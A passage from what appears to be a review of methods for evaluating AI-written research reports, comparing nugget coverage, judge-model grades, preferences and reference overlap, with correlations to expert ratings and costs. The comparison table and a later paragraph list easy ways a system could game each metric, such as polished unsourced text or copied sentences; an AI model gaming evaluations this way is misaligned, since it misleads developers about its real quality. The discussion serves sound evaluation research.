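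A flat count like this doesn't show how the covered facts are spread across subtopics. Suppose a request has four subtopics with four facts each. A report that covers all four facts about one subtopic and a report that covers one fact about each subtopic both have a recall of 4/16 = 0.25. Huang and colleagues therefore compute two scores from the same yes-or-no verdicts. Breadth gives equal weight to each main branch. Depth rewards facts that continue a chain the report has already covered, and gives reduced credit when a step in the chain is missing. The overall score is the square root of breadth times depth.

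Three experts rated 72 reports, from six systems on 12 tasks. Their overall ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.597 with the flat count and 0.833 with the score based on breadth and depth. Both scores used the same verdicts on the questions, so all of the gain came from how the program combined them. The experts rated breadth and depth at the same time as overall quality, which may have led them to value the things the new score measures. Each correlation was also calculated from only six reports before averaging. Even so, this is good evidence that experts care how facts fit together, which neither plain recall nor recall weighted by importance measures.

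The flat count's 0.597 is almost the same as the 0.59 that Han and colleagues found for a single overall grade. But the reports and experts were different, so the figures don't show that the two methods are equally good.

Experts also distinguish form from support. *Mind2Report* (2026) compared automatic scores for commercial reports with experts' ratings. A judge's structure score correlated at 0.62 with the experts' ratings of quality but only 0.29 with their ratings of reliability. For the hallucination score, where higher is worse, the correlations were -0.41 with quality and -0.83 with reliability. The experts' overall ratings correlated more strongly with the hallucination score (-0.69) than with the structure score (0.55), so if an evaluation has room for only one measure, support may be more informative than form.

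Some studies check the judge's individual verdicts instead of its overall grades:

- *ResearchRubrics* (2025) had judge models and people apply the same criteria to research reports. On yes-or-no verdicts, the models' macro F1 against the people's labels was 0.72 to 0.76, which is at least 12 points below the best agreement among people. Allowing partial credit lowered it by about 20 points.
- In Huang and colleagues' test on 3,695 verdicts, partial credit also lowered agreement, from 0.893 to 0.806 for the best judge.
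- *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared three judge models with three experienced financial analysts on 4,052 items. The models agreed with the analysts on 84.8% of items on average, and the analysts agreed with one another on 81.1%.
- *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports that all five annotators endorsed the judge's score on 88.6% of 254 criteria. The annotators saw the score and its reasoning first, however, which tends to raise agreement, as NIST's assessors showed when they could see GPT-4o's labels.

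These results mostly favor narrow questions with two possible answers, like those in ARGUE. To give a single grade from 1 to 10, the judge has to make many such decisions at once and weigh them against each other.

### Choosing between the methods

| | Overlap with a reference | Grade from a judge model | Preference | Sentence support and nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work for each request | a reference report | none, or guidance from an expert | none | a nugget list with its documents |
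| Work for each report | almost none | one or more model calls | comparisons with other reports | a check of every sentence |
| Scoring a later system | same reference | same prompt, but a new judge model may shift the scores | new comparisons | same list, if its documents are complete enough |
| Detail about failures | none | weak dimensions | none | missing nuggets and unsupported sentences |
| Easy way to cheat | imitate the expected wording | write polished text without sources | improve the presentation | copy sentences from the sources |

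The cost of grading depends on how much the judge has to do. Han and colleagues' full procedure, including the checks on claims, costs $0.50 to $1.00 per report. The Auto-Judge data contain 7,198 RAGTIME reports, according to Farzi and colleagues, so grading them all at that rate would cost $3,600 to $7,200. That is far less than a TREC campaign costs, though a single rating per report would cost even less. Users may provide preference votes for free, but each vote applies only to the two answers the user read, so a new system needs new votes.

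Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues make the strongest argument for using nuggets to improve a system. If an answer lacks a nugget, its developer can check whether the search missed the document or the model ignored it, two faults that need different fixes. A lost preference vote doesn't help locate the fault, and a judge model's written explanations are hard to compare across hundreds of cases because they have no fixed structure.

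All the methods can be gamed. The results also depend on which judge model writes the test, since Claude Opus 5's lead in *DRBench Pro* narrowed when Kimi K2.6 built the tasks instead of another Claude model. But the easiest way to cheat on support and coverage is to copy accurate sentences from relevant documents, which at least gives the reader correct information, while the easiest way to raise a style grade may produce a well-written report that contains errors.

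Sentence support and nugget coverage are therefore the better choice for comparing research systems and for reports whose readers will rely on the citations. Preferences suit a company that wants to know which of two products the public likes more. Overlap scores are useful mainly as a free check during development, when good reference texts already exist. Grades are most useful for judging structure and analysis, which sentence support and nugget coverage don't measure, and an evaluation of long reports should include grades.

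But it should not average them into one number. Han and colleagues' overall score is the mean of all seven dimensions. On that score, GPT-5.2 writing from memory got 5.89 and Claude Opus 4.5 as a deep research agent got 5.98, but on information integrity they got 2.11 and 5.96.
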